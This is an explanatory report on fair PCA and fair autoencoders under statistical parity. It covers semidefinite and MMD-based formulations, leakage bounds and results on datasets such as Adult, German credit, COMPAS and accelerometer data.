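# Fair PCA and fair variational autoencoders: removing protected attributes from data under statistical parity

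## What fair representations and statistical parity are

Fair representation learning is a group of machine learning methods that transform a dataset so that it keeps most of its useful content but no longer reveals a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. Each person's data becomes a new, usually much shorter list of numbers, called the representation, which the data's owner can share with analysts or feed to other models. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the goal as a space in which protected attributes are statistically independent of the other features. Two standard compression methods have fair versions: principal component analysis (PCA), which is linear, and the variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. Both can work without labels, so nobody has to decide in advance what the data will help to predict. In this report, X is a person's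 features, A is the protected attribute, Y is the task label, meaning the outcome a later model might predict, and Z is the representation.

Health insurers have considered adjusting rates based on activity patterns from customers' fitness trackers. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, worked through an example using accelerometer readings from about 6,000 women in a US health survey. They averaged each woman's weekdays into 20-minute blocks, reduced the result to five numbers per person and sorted the women into three clusters with similar daily activity. An insurer could treat each cluster as a risk class. At that stage nobody knows what any customer will cost, so there is no Y. The rates must still satisfy legal fairness rules on sex, race and age, and if the clusters happen to separate older from younger customers, the insurer may unintentionally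 price by age.

### PCA and autoencoders

PCA replaces a person's d features with k numbers, where k is smaller than d, by projecting the data onto a flat k-dimensional subspace. Suppose every feature has mean zero, and let U be a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The representation of a person x is $z = U^\top x$, and $Uz$ is the approximation of x rebuilt from it. PCA picks the U with the smallest total squared error,

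$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - UU^\top x_i \rVert^2 .$$

By Pythagoras, the squared length of each point splits into a part that the projection keeps and a part that it loses, so minimizing the error is the same as maximizing the variance of the projected data. In the solution, the columns of U are the k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ with the largest eigenvalues. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) start from this solution in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that Σ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that direction. The explained variance is the share of the total variance that the projection keeps, $\mathrm{trace}(U^\top \Sigma U)/\mathrm{trace}(\Sigma)$. It differs a lot between datasets. In Olfat and Aswani's tests, five components kept 88 percent of the variance of one dataset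 but only 11 percent of the variance of Adult, a set of census records that fairness researchers often use.

An autoencoder does the same job as PCA, but with nonlinear maps instead of linear ones. Its encoder, a neural network, turns x into a short latent code z. A second network, the decoder, turns z back into an approximation of x, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error. A longer code usually loses less information. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, trained a small autoencoder on 22 survey answers, scaled to unit variance, from people in Canada. With a code of three numbers, the mean squared error was 0.45, so nearly half the variation was lost. The error fell to 0.03 with a code of 22 numbers. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code.

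Fair autoencoders often give the decoder the protected attribute A as well as the code Z, as in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018). Z can then leave out A and still allow a good reconstruction.

### Why deleting the protected column is not enough

Deleting A before compression can leave information about A in the data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to redundant encodings, meaning other features that predict A. The insurer's data contained only movement readings, yet after ordinary PCA, women over 40 made up 43 percent of one cluster and 9 percent of another. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe an example from St George's Hospital Medical School. Human assessors there had rejected applications with spelling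 and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. A screening system built on those decisions associated race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance, and the association persisted after the applicants' English had improved.

Bingham and colleagues tested the deletion strategy harder in an audit first released in February 2026. They used a self-organizing map, a grid of prototype points that spreads out over the data during training. For each person in turn, training moves the nearest prototype and its neighbours on the grid a little closer to that person. The auditors then gave every person three coordinates: the grid position of the nearest prototype (two numbers) and the distance to it. They looked up the withheld ages only after this was done. On 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey, the distance coordinate alone had a rank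 correlation with age of between 0.52 and 0.85 across five countries, although no single question correlated with age above 0.35. For US census records, they first removed every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute exceeded 0.3. That left 25 of 40 columns, none of which correlated with age above 0.27. The map's correlation with age was still 0.83, and with income 0.69.

PCA, autoencoders and three other methods reached at most 0.44 in the same tests, even when the auditors took the best linear combination of all their coordinates. These low scores don't show that PCA or autoencoders remove age, because the score detects only linear relationships and a nonlinear model can use others. The largest autoencoder scored only 0.42, yet it rebuilt the Canadian answers almost perfectly, so its code must have held practically everything that the answers reveal about age. The 0.85 is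 surprisingly high for a single distance that nobody fitted to age, and a replication would be welcome. The weaker conclusion, that age survives the removal of its own column and its strong proxies, doesn't depend on that figure, because PCA's coordinates still had a correlation of 0.36 with age on the filtered census data.

### Three criteria, one of which needs no labels

If deletion fails, the data owner needs some other standard of success. The common ones concern a yes-or-no decision $\hat Y$, such as whether to grant a loan. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, asks that every group get the favourable decision at the same rate:

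$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes parity as similar to but stricter than the US "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest rate.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that compare people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity equalizes the true positive rates,

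$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1),$$

and equalized odds asks for the same equality at Y = 0 as well, which equalizes the false positive rates. Some invented figures for 200 loan applicants, 100 in each group, show how the criteria come apart.

| Group | Outcome | Applicants | Approved by rule 1 | Approved by rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | would repay (Y = 1) | 60 | 48 | 48 |
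| A = 0 | would default (Y = 0) | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| A = 1 | would repay (Y = 1) | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| A = 1 | would default (Y = 0) | 70 | 14 | 32 |

Rule 1 lends to 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it approves 56 people in the first group and 38 in the second, a parity gap of 18 points. It also fails the four-fifths test, because 38 is 68 percent of 56. Rule 2 approves 56 people in each group. It satisfies parity and equal opportunity but violates equalized odds, because it lends to 46 percent of defaulters in the second group and 20 percent in the first.

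The base rates here are 60 percent and 30 percent, the shares of each group who would repay. Whenever base rates differ, approving exactly the people who would repay violates parity. Hardt and colleagues count this against the criterion. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) also object that a firm can satisfy parity while deliberately picking the wrong people from one group.

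Parity nevertheless has the practical advantage that anyone can check it from the totals alone (56 and 38, or 56 and 56), without knowing who would have repaid. The other two formulas contain Y, so the insurer with its activity data cannot evaluate them. Kleindessner and colleagues offer an equal-opportunity version of their fair PCA, but it runs the procedure only on people with Y = 1, which requires labels and ties the representation to one task. Label-free methods therefore use parity more or less by default. Olfat and Aswani acknowledge the complaint that parity is too strict, and point out that one can condition on Y where a label exists.

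"Without labels" means without Y, but training still requires A. A procedure cannot make two groups look alike without data on who belongs to which, so an organization that never recorded race cannot use these methods to remove race from its data. Whether users also need A after training depends on the design. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a method for adapting pretrained neural networks, uses A only during training. The encoder of Madras and colleagues can take A as an input, in which case the user must supply it for every new person.

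### What independence guarantees

The case for fair representations rests on a short proof. Suppose Z is independent of A, so that Z has the same distribution in every group. Someone now makes decisions from Z alone. Let h(z) be the probability that a person with representation z gets a yes; it is simply 0 or 1 if the rule involves no chance. Then for every group a,

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = E[h(Z) \mid A = a] = E[h(Z)] = P(\hat Y = 1).$$

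The first equality holds because the decision depends only on Z, and the second because Z has the same distribution for every value of A. The right-hand side does not contain a, so all groups get a yes at the same rate. With more than two possible outcomes, the same argument applies to each one.

The proof holds however h was chosen. It could be a neural network that a bank trained purely for accuracy, or a rule that someone designed to disadvantage one group. This makes it attractive to modify the data instead of the decision, because the data's owner only has to do it once and every later user gets the same guarantee.

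The guarantee applies only when the bank uses Z alone. If the bank adds another column W, the guarantee no longer applies, even if W is also independent of A. For example, if Z and W are the results of two separate fair coin tosses and A records whether they match, neither result alone gives any information about A, but the two together determine it.

Exact independence is generally out of reach in practice, as Tang and colleagues concede, so the approximate version matters more. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of Z in the two groups. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of values,

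$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \max_S \lvert P_0(S) - P_1(S) \rvert ,$$

and when Z takes finitely many values it equals half the sum of $\lvert P_0(z) - P_1(z)\rvert$ over all z. A decision without chance says yes on some set S of representations, so its parity gap is $\lvert P_0(S) - P_1(S)\rvert$, which by definition cannot exceed the maximum. A decision that involves chance is an average over such rules and cannot exceed it either. Dwork and colleagues accordingly define statistical parity "up to bias ε" as a total variation distance of at most ε.

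Suppose Z takes three values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one group and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the other. The distance between the two distributions is 0.1. A bank that approves exactly the people with the first value produces a parity gap of 10 points, and no rule based on Z can produce a larger one.

The same distance also limits leakage, the information about A that a classifier can still recover from Z. Researchers measure leakage with a probe, a classifier trained to predict A from Z. A probe's prediction is itself a decision made from Z, so its true positive rate minus its false positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance, and the best possible probe attains it. Madras and colleagues use this fact by training the encoder against an adversary that is trained to maximize this difference. If the best possible probe correctly classifies 60 percent of the people in each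 group, then some decision made from Z has a parity gap of 20 points. But researchers can't be sure they have found the best possible probe. A weak one gives only a lower bound on the distance, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* warns that later users with more powerful models may recover information that the original test missed.

For leakage along a straight line, Bingham and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. Take a weighted sum ζ of the coordinates of Z, with standard deviation σ and correlation r with a two-valued A, and let p be the share of people with A = 1. The covariance of ζ and A is p(1 − p) times the difference between the group means, and it follows that

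$$\lvert E[\zeta \mid A = 1] - E[\zeta \mid A = 0] \rvert = \frac{\lvert r \rvert\, \sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

If the two groups are of equal size and r = 0.8, their means are 1.6 standard deviations apart, so at least one cut-off on ζ must give the groups unequal rates.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Total variation is awkward to estimate when Z is continuous. In a finite sample no two people share exactly the same z, so a naive count makes any two groups look completely distinct. Many methods instead use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues developed for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. It requires a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that scores the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 / 2s^2)$, for example, is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that the width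 s sets. The definition is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_0, P_1) = \sup_{\lVert f \rVert_k \le 1} \big( E_{P_0}[f(Z)] - E_{P_1}[f(Z)] \big),$$

where f ranges over the functions that the kernel generates, and the limit on the norm of f excludes those that change too steeply. For representations $u_1, \dots, u_n$ from one group and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ from the other, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate

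$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} k(u_i, u_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} k(v_i, v_j) - \frac{2}{nm} \sum_{i,j} k(u_i, v_j).$$

This is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups overlap completely, the terms cancel except for sampling noise, which can make the estimate slightly negative.

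Which differences MMD can detect depends on the kernel. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), MMD is a true distance when the kernel is "characteristic", as the Gaussian kernel is, meaning it equals zero only for identical distributions. The linear kernel, the dot product $z^\top z'$, is not characteristic. With it, the squared MMD equals the squared distance between the two group means, so groups with the same mean have an MMD of zero even if their spreads are very different.

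Even with a good kernel, a small MMD is a weaker guarantee than a small total variation distance. It limits the gap between groups only for decision rules as smooth as the functions f in the definition. Under the Gaussian kernel, this excludes a hard cut-off, which is how most lenders would use a score.

### The first learned fair representations

The idea of processing data once for all later users goes back to Dwork and colleagues, who divided the work between a trusted data owner and a vendor with its own aims. Their scheme needed someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it had no procedure for people outside the original set. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) turned the idea into a learning problem.

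Their method places K prototypes $v_1, \dots, v_K$ among the data and assigns a person x to prototype k with a probability $M_k(x)$ that decreases with the distance between x and $v_k$. Training moves the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of three losses. The parity loss is the absolute difference between the two groups' average values of $M_k$, summed over all prototypes. The reconstruction loss is the squared error between x and the blend $\sum_k M_k(x) v_k$, and the prediction loss measures how badly a weighted sum of the $M_k$ predicts Y. The prediction loss requires labels, so Olfat and Aswani class the method as supervised learning. Removing that loss leaves compression with a penalty on group differences, which is the template for the label-free methods.

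Zemel and colleagues tested the method on German credit data, on Adult and on the hospital records of 147,473 patients. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the two groups' probabilities of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027. With ten prototypes, for example, the total variation distance between the groups would be below 1.4 percentage points. They also used the representation to predict age, although they had trained it to predict income. Compared with a predictor trained on the raw features, accuracy was less than 7 percent lower and the parity gap was more than 97 percent smaller.

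These figures are more limited than they seem. The independence proof applies to a vendor who receives only a prototype drawn at random for each person. In the age experiment, the predictor received the whole list of probabilities $M_1(x), \dots, M_K(x)$. The parity loss equalizes only the group averages of those probabilities, so, as with the linear kernel, their distributions can still differ between groups. Zemel and colleagues prove equal average scores for linear predictors, and their probe for A was also linear. The proof does not cover a vendor who uses a cut-off to turn such a score into decisions, because a cut-off is nonlinear.

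## Fair PCA as constrained optimization

Ordinary PCA keeps the k directions with the most variance. Fair PCA adds the condition that the two groups must look alike after projection. Olfat and Aswani first set the problem up this way, with conditions on the groups' means and covariances and a convex program to find the projection. *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) later replaced both the conditions and the program.

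### A definition through classifiers

Olfat and Aswani define fairness by how well a classifier can guess A from Z. A classifier h gives every representation z a score, and a cut-off c turns the score into a guess: A = 1 if h(z) ≤ c, and A = 0 otherwise. They call a projection Δ(h)-fair if, for every c,

$$\lvert P(h(Z) \le c \mid A = 1) - P(h(Z) \le c \mid A = 0) \rvert \le \Delta(h).$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the classifier's true positive rate and its false positive rate. It is 0 for a guess that ignores z and 1 for a guess that is always right. For a family F of classifiers, such as all linear ones, Δ(F) bounds this difference for every member.

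If a bank picks a classifier from F to predict loan repayment, its lending rule has the form h(z) ≤ c with h in F, so the definition's inequality applies and the bank's parity gap cannot exceed Δ(F). In practice the gap will often be smaller, because the bank is not trying to sort people by A. If F contained every possible classifier, the smallest valid Δ(F) would be the total variation distance between the groups. A bound for a smaller family is easier to check but covers fewer classifiers, so a bound for linear classifiers does not limit the parity gap of a bank that uses a neural network.

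Since the true probabilities are unknown, Olfat and Aswani estimate Δ(F) from a sample. They show that with n people, the true value exceeds the estimate by at most $8\sqrt{V/n} + \eta$, with probability at least $1 - \exp(-n\eta^2/2)$. Here V is the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible its members are. For linear classifiers on k numbers, V is k + 1. With five components and 10,000 people, the first term alone is 0.20. The result therefore proves that the estimate converges, but for a dataset of ordinary size it allows a true parity gap 20 percentage points larger than the measured one.

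### From classifiers to means and covariances

Checking every linear classifier while searching for the best projection is infeasible, so Olfat and Aswani look for a simpler condition that covers them all. A linear classifier scores people by a weighted sum $\zeta = w^\top U^\top x$. Its largest difference between the two groups over all cut-offs is the largest vertical distance between their cumulative distribution functions of ζ, which cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of ζ. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

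The divergence has a closed form if ζ is normally distributed in both groups. With means $m_0, m_1$ and variances $\sigma_0^2, \sigma_1^2$, the chain of inequalities gives

$$\Delta(h) \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(m_1 - m_0)^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1}\,.$$

With $r = \sigma_0^2/\sigma_1^2$, the terms without means add up to r − ln r − 1, which is zero at r = 1 and positive everywhere else. The bound is therefore zero exactly when the two groups have the same mean and variance.

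The formula is only a rough predictor of leakage. If the variances are equal and the means are half a standard deviation apart, it gives 0.25, while the true largest difference is 0.20. If the means are equal and the first group's standard deviation is twice the second's, it gives 0.64, while the true figure is 0.16. The formula is useful for showing that the projection should equalize the groups' means and variances. For data that are not normal, Olfat and Aswani note that a similar bound holds with extra terms for each group's departure from a normal distribution. Equalizing means and variances does not reduce those terms.

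The gap between the group means of ζ and the gap between its group variances must both be small for every w. Let f be the difference between the groups' mean feature vectors and $Q = \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0$ the difference between their covariance matrices. The gap in means is $w^\top U^\top f$, which is small for all w of limited length if the vector $U^\top f$ is short. The gap in variances is $w^\top U^\top Q U w$, which is small for all such w if $U^\top Q U$ has a small spectral norm. For a symmetric matrix, this norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue.

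Choosing directions perpendicular to f always closes the mean gap. But as Kleindessner and colleagues point out, no projection closes the covariance gap when one group varies more than the other in every direction, because that group still varies more after projection.

### The semidefinite program

Olfat and Aswani search for the d × d matrix $\Pi = UU^\top$ instead of U. This matrix has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its rank is k. The variance that the projection keeps, $\mathrm{trace}(U^\top \Sigma U)$, becomes ⟨Σ, Π⟩, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. This is linear in Π, which makes it easy to maximize. But the rank condition makes the set of allowed matrices non-convex, because an average of two projection matrices usually has a higher rank than either. A solver can therefore get stuck in a local optimum.

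The usual remedy is to require only that the eigenvalues of Π lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k. This is called the trace relaxation because the eigenvalues sum to the trace. For plain PCA, the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the original. Each direction gets a weight between 0 and 1, the weights total at most k, and giving full weight to the k directions with the most variance is optimal. Olfat and Aswani prove that the k leading eigenvectors of any relaxed solution solve the original problem.

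They then add the fairness conditions to the relaxed problem. With Σ in place of their $X^\top X$, which only rescales μ, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\Pi,\,t}\quad & \langle \Sigma, \Pi \rangle - \mu t \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathrm{trace}(\Pi) \le k, \qquad 0 \preceq \Pi \preceq I, \\
& \langle \Pi, f f^\top \rangle \le \delta^2, \\
& \begin{bmatrix} tI & \Pi M_+ \\ M_+^\top \Pi & I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad
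\begin{bmatrix} tI & \Pi M_- \\ M_-^\top \Pi & I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The sign ⪰ 0 means that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and such conditions make the problem a semidefinite program. The objective increases with variance and decreases by μ for every unit of t. The line with the trace is the relaxation, and the next line is the mean constraint. For a true projection, $\langle \Pi, ff^\top \rangle$ equals the squared length of $U^\top f$, so δ is the largest permitted distance between the projected group means.

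The two block matrices control the covariance gap. The standard way of writing a norm as a semidefinite condition needs a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, but Q usually has both positive and negative ones. So Olfat and Aswani pick a number φ at least as large as the spectral norm of Q and work with φI + Q and φI − Q, neither of which has a negative eigenvalue. They factor these into $M_+ M_+^\top$ and $M_- M_-^\top$. The block conditions then require t to be at least as large as the norms of Π(φI + Q)Π and Π(φI − Q)Π. For a true projection, the larger of these norms is φ plus the covariance gap, so a lower t means a smaller gap.

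Once the program is solved, the k eigenvectors of Π with the largest eigenvalues become the columns of U. The program also has a kernel version for nonlinear projections, and adding copies of the fairness constraints extends it to more protected attributes.

### Tests on 15 datasets

Olfat and Aswani took 15 public datasets and chose one attribute in each to protect. They trained on 70 percent of the records and tested on the rest, with five components, δ = 0 and μ = 0.01, and averaged the results over five random splits. The probes were support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes by the widest margin they can. One was linear, and the other used a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries. Each probe's score is the largest difference between its true and false positive rates across all cut-offs.

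The table lists seven of the datasets. Each cell gives the result for plain PCA, then with the mean constraint, then with both constraints.

| Dataset | Explained variance (%) | Linear probe | Gaussian-kernel probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11 → 9 → 5 | 0.54 → 0.14 → 0.07 | 0.54 → 0.35 → 0.15 |
| German credit | 11 → 11 → 9 | 0.21 → 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.33 → 0.29 |
| Recidivism | 56 → 47 → 39 | 0.24 → 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.16 → 0.21 |
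| Magic | 62 → 30 → 25 | 0.32 → 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.33 → 0.21 → 0.30 |
| Statlog | 88 → 22 → 8 | 0.79 → 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.79 → 0.69 → 0.44 |
| Steel | 46 → 41 → 12 | 0.64 → 0.19 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.51 → 0.22 |
| Wine quality | 50 → 37 → 10 | 0.97 → 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.96 → 0.51 → 0.13 |

The wine data show the benefit and the drawback most clearly. They cover 6,497 red and white wines with 11 measured inputs and a quality score, according to *Cubic-Regularized Newton for Spectral Constrained Matrix Optimization and its Application to Fairness* (2022). Olfat and Aswani don't name the protected attribute, but the starting score of 0.97 would fit the colour of the wine. The mean constraint lowers the linear probe's score to 0.21, but the curved probe still scores 0.51, so some decision rule based on Z would have a parity gap of about 51 points. Adding the covariance constraint lowers the two scores to 0.06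 and 0.13 but loses four fifths of the variance that plain PCA kept.

The mean constraint lowered the linear probe's score on all 15 datasets, but on its own it left the curved probe's score unchanged or slightly higher on three. Adding the covariance constraint raised the curved probe's score on three others, including Magic and the recidivism data. A small score doesn't necessarily mean that Z contains information about A. Even a Z with no such information would score slightly above zero, because the measure takes the largest difference over all cut-offs in a finite test set.

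Explained variance is a poor guide to how useful Z remains. Olfat and Aswani trained a linear SVM to predict a label Y from the projected data and reported its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the wine data, the projection with both constraints lost most of the variance, but the AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for plain PCA, and the classifier's parity gap fell from 0.75 to 0.05. On the recidivism data, the projection kept much more of its variance, but the AUC dropped from 0.69 to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

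These tests also suggest that a probe's score is not a reliable upper bound on the parity gap. No linear classifier for Y can have a larger parity gap than the best linear classifier for A. Yet on Statlog with the mean constraint, the linear probe scored 0.23 and the classifier for Y had a gap of 0.33. The two experiments may have used different splits and columns, but the probe can also miss the best linear rule because SVM training does not directly maximize the difference between true and false positive rates.

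The closest competing method in the tests, by Calmon and colleagues, randomly replaces each record according to an optimized table of probabilities. The table grows so fast with the number of features that Olfat and Aswani had to limit it to three features with eight bins each. Fair PCA usually leaked less information about the protected attribute, but this limit made the other method a weak baseline.

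### The activity clusters

For the insurer's accelerometer data, Olfat and Aswani set μ to 0.1 and used being over 40 as the protected attribute. They formed the three clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method. Overall, 36 percent of the women were over 40.

| Share over 40 | Plain PCA | Mean constraint | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 43% | 34% | 36% |
| Cluster 2 | 33% | 39% | 36% |
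| Cluster 3 | 9% | 33% | 37% |

The fairness constraints changed which habits separated the clusters. After plain PCA, the clusters differed most after three in the afternoon, so an insurer would have judged customers mainly by their evening activity. The results from the fair versions instead suggested grouping women by their activity between eight and five.

Most of the improvement came from the mean constraint. The result also covers only the division of age at 40. The sample included girls as young as 12, and one cluster could hold far more teenagers than another even if both had the same share of women over 40. The data contained no medical costs, so the experiment could not test whether the fair clusters would still help an insurer predict them.

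### Groups that differ only in shape

Matching means and covariances makes the distributions of two groups identical if both are normal. Lee and colleagues built a small dataset to show that the groups can still differ if one is not. It has three features and 150 people per group. The first group follows a normal distribution stretched along the diagonal (1, 1, 1). The second forms two round clumps of equal size, centred at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Both groups have mean zero and the same covariance matrix, so f and Q are zero up to sampling noise, and the constraints of Olfat and Aswani have almost no effect. When Lee and colleagues projected the data to two dimensions, both plain PCA and the semidefinite program left the two clumps visible.

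The difference affects even simple decisions. Along the diagonal, the best single cut-off has a parity gap of 23 percentage points, although the normal formula gives a bound of zero. A rule that approves everyone between 1.1 and 2.4 units from the centre, on either side, approves 96 percent of the second group and 36 percent of the first.

Lee and colleagues therefore require the whole projected distributions to match, and they measure the difference by the MMD with a Gaussian kernel. On the three-feature data, their method merged the clumps with the other group. The two groups match exactly only on the plane perpendicular to the diagonal, which captures 6 percent of the total variance, compared with 97 percent for the best plane for ordinary PCA.

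Another remedy is to match more moments, meaning averages of products of the coordinates. Aswani and Olfat (2019), in *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems*, acknowledge that earlier moment-based methods, including their own, used only first or second moments and lacked theoretical analysis. They propose a sequence of optimization problems with increasingly many moment constraints and prove that it approaches full independence. In the three-feature example, matching third moments would not help, because both groups are symmetric. Matching fourth moments would help, because along the diagonal they are 28.8 for the first group and 10.8 for the second.

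### Searching with a growing penalty

Lee and colleagues solve for U directly:

$$\max_{U^\top U = I} \ \mathrm{trace}(U^\top \Sigma U) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{MMD}^2(U) = 0,$$

where MMD²(U) is the squared MMD between the two projected groups. The matrices with perpendicular unit columns form a curved surface called the Stiefel manifold. The search moves along this surface, so every candidate is a true projection onto k dimensions and there is no rank condition to relax.

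The fairness constraint enters as a penalty. For a given weight ρ, the algorithm minimizes

$$-\mathrm{trace}(U^\top \Sigma U) + \rho\, \mathrm{MMD}^2(U).$$

The algorithm begins with a modest ρ and a rough solution. If MMD² is still above a tolerance τ, it doubles ρ and continues from the current U, while the required precision gets stricter each round. It stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if U has almost stopped changing, the precision has reached its final level and MMD² is below τ. The kernel's width is the median distance between people after ordinary PCA. The algorithm uses an exact formula for the gradient to compute which way to move U. A step that lowers MMD² raises the similarity between people from different groups relative to the similarity within each group.

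Lee and colleagues prove only a local guarantee. They assume that each round ends close to a local minimum of the penalized objective. With an unlimited penalty and perfect precision, the final U is then a local minimum of MMD², and if its MMD is zero, no other fair projection nearby keeps more variance. A better projection may exist further away, and the search can also end at a U that is not fair.

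Unlike the classifier-based definition, the sample MMD can be computed exactly, without searching for the best classifier. Its error margin also doesn't depend on the number of components. With $n$ people in each group, the margin is $4/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term for the desired confidence. This is still wide. For groups of 500, the first term alone is 0.18, while a typical MMD in the results below is 0.07 (an MMD² of 0.005).

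### What the MMD constraint achieved

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. The protected attribute was sex in Adult, age in the German credit data and race in COMPAS, a set of recidivism records. Because the computation needed for MMD² grows with the square of the sample size, they cut Adult to 2,261 records and COMPAS to 2,468. Each cell below gives the results for plain PCA, the semidefinite program at its stricter setting, and the MMD method with τ = 0.001, in that order. The last column is the parity gap of a Gaussian-kernel SVM that predicts Y from Z.

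| Dataset and components | Explained variance (%) | MMD² | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 | 7.8 / 3.7 / 6.0 | 0.349 / 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.20 / 0.01 / 0.03 |
| Adult, 10 | 21.8 / 15.5 / 18.7 | 0.195 / 0.004 / 0.005 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.14 |
| German credit, 2 | 11.4 / 7.3 / 10.2 | 0.147 / 0.015 / 0.018 | 0.12 / 0.03 / 0.05 |
| German credit, 10 | 38.3 / 29.8 / 34.1 | 0.130 / 0.020 / 0.020 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.12 |
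| COMPAS, 2 | 39.3 / 34.4 / 34.0 | 0.092 / 0.011 / 0.005 | 0.29 / 0.10 / 0.12 |

On Adult and German credit, the MMD method kept more variance than the semidefinite program at about the same MMD². On COMPAS, it kept slightly less variance and had a lower MMD². The semidefinite program's parity gap was one or two points smaller in four of the five rows and the same in the fifth.

The results with ten components are less encouraging. On Adult, MMD² fell by 97 percent, but the parity gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14. On German credit, the gap did not change. One possible reason is that a small MMD restrains only smooth decision rules. Another is a flaw in the experiment. On German credit, the SVM predicted Y with 99.9 percent accuracy after all three projections, which is hard to believe for credit risk. Lee and colleagues may have tested it on its own training data or left the label among the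 features. A classifier that is almost always right reproduces the labels, so its parity gap is close to the difference in base rates, whatever the projection did.

Kleindessner and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code and added other classifiers. On Adult with ten components, a linear SVM had a parity gap of 0.18 after plain PCA and 0.03 after either fair method. For a small neural network, the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.09 with the semidefinite program and 0.08 with the MMD method. With ten components, then, both methods protect against linear models but much less reliably against flexible ones.

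A stricter tolerance of τ = 0.000001 reduced the Gaussian-kernel SVM's gap to 0.05 in the rerun, but the linear SVM then predicted Y = 0 for everyone, so its accuracy of 75.11 percent was exactly the share of people with Y = 0. The strict setting was also unstable, as one might expect from a search with only local guarantees. It kept 15.5 percent of the variance in the original experiment and 12.4 percent in the rerun, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 4.2 points between splits.

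### Why the trace relaxation can fail under fairness constraints

Lee and colleagues also object to the semidefinite program itself. Olfat and Aswani justified the trace relaxation with their proof for plain PCA and then added the fairness constraints. But the proof relies on the k leading eigenvectors of a relaxed solution forming an allowed projection, and these eigenvectors may violate the fairness constraints even if the relaxed matrix satisfies them.

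An invented example with two features and k = 1 shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, the group means are equal, and Q is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. The first feature then varies more in one group, and the second varies more in the other. A direction at an angle θ to the first axis has a covariance gap of |cos 2θ|. The gap is zero at 45 degrees, where the projection keeps 2.5 of the total variance of 5. With φ = 1, a search among true projections would pick a 45-degree direction for every μ above 1.5.

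In the relaxed program, Π can be any symmetric matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, as long as its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and a + c ≤ 1. The variance term is 4a + c, and the block conditions reduce to

$$t \ge 2\left(\max(a, c)^2 + b^2\right).$$

A nonzero b increases t without adding variance, so the solution has b = 0, whereas the 45-degree projections have b = ½ or b = −½. For μ below 1.5, the solution puts more weight on the first feature than on the second, so its leading eigenvector is the first feature alone. That direction has the most variance and the largest possible covariance gap. For larger μ, Π is a multiple of the identity matrix and has no unique leading eigenvector, so no value of μ reliably leads to the fair direction. The relaxed program can reduce t by spreading weight over several directions without making any of them fairer.

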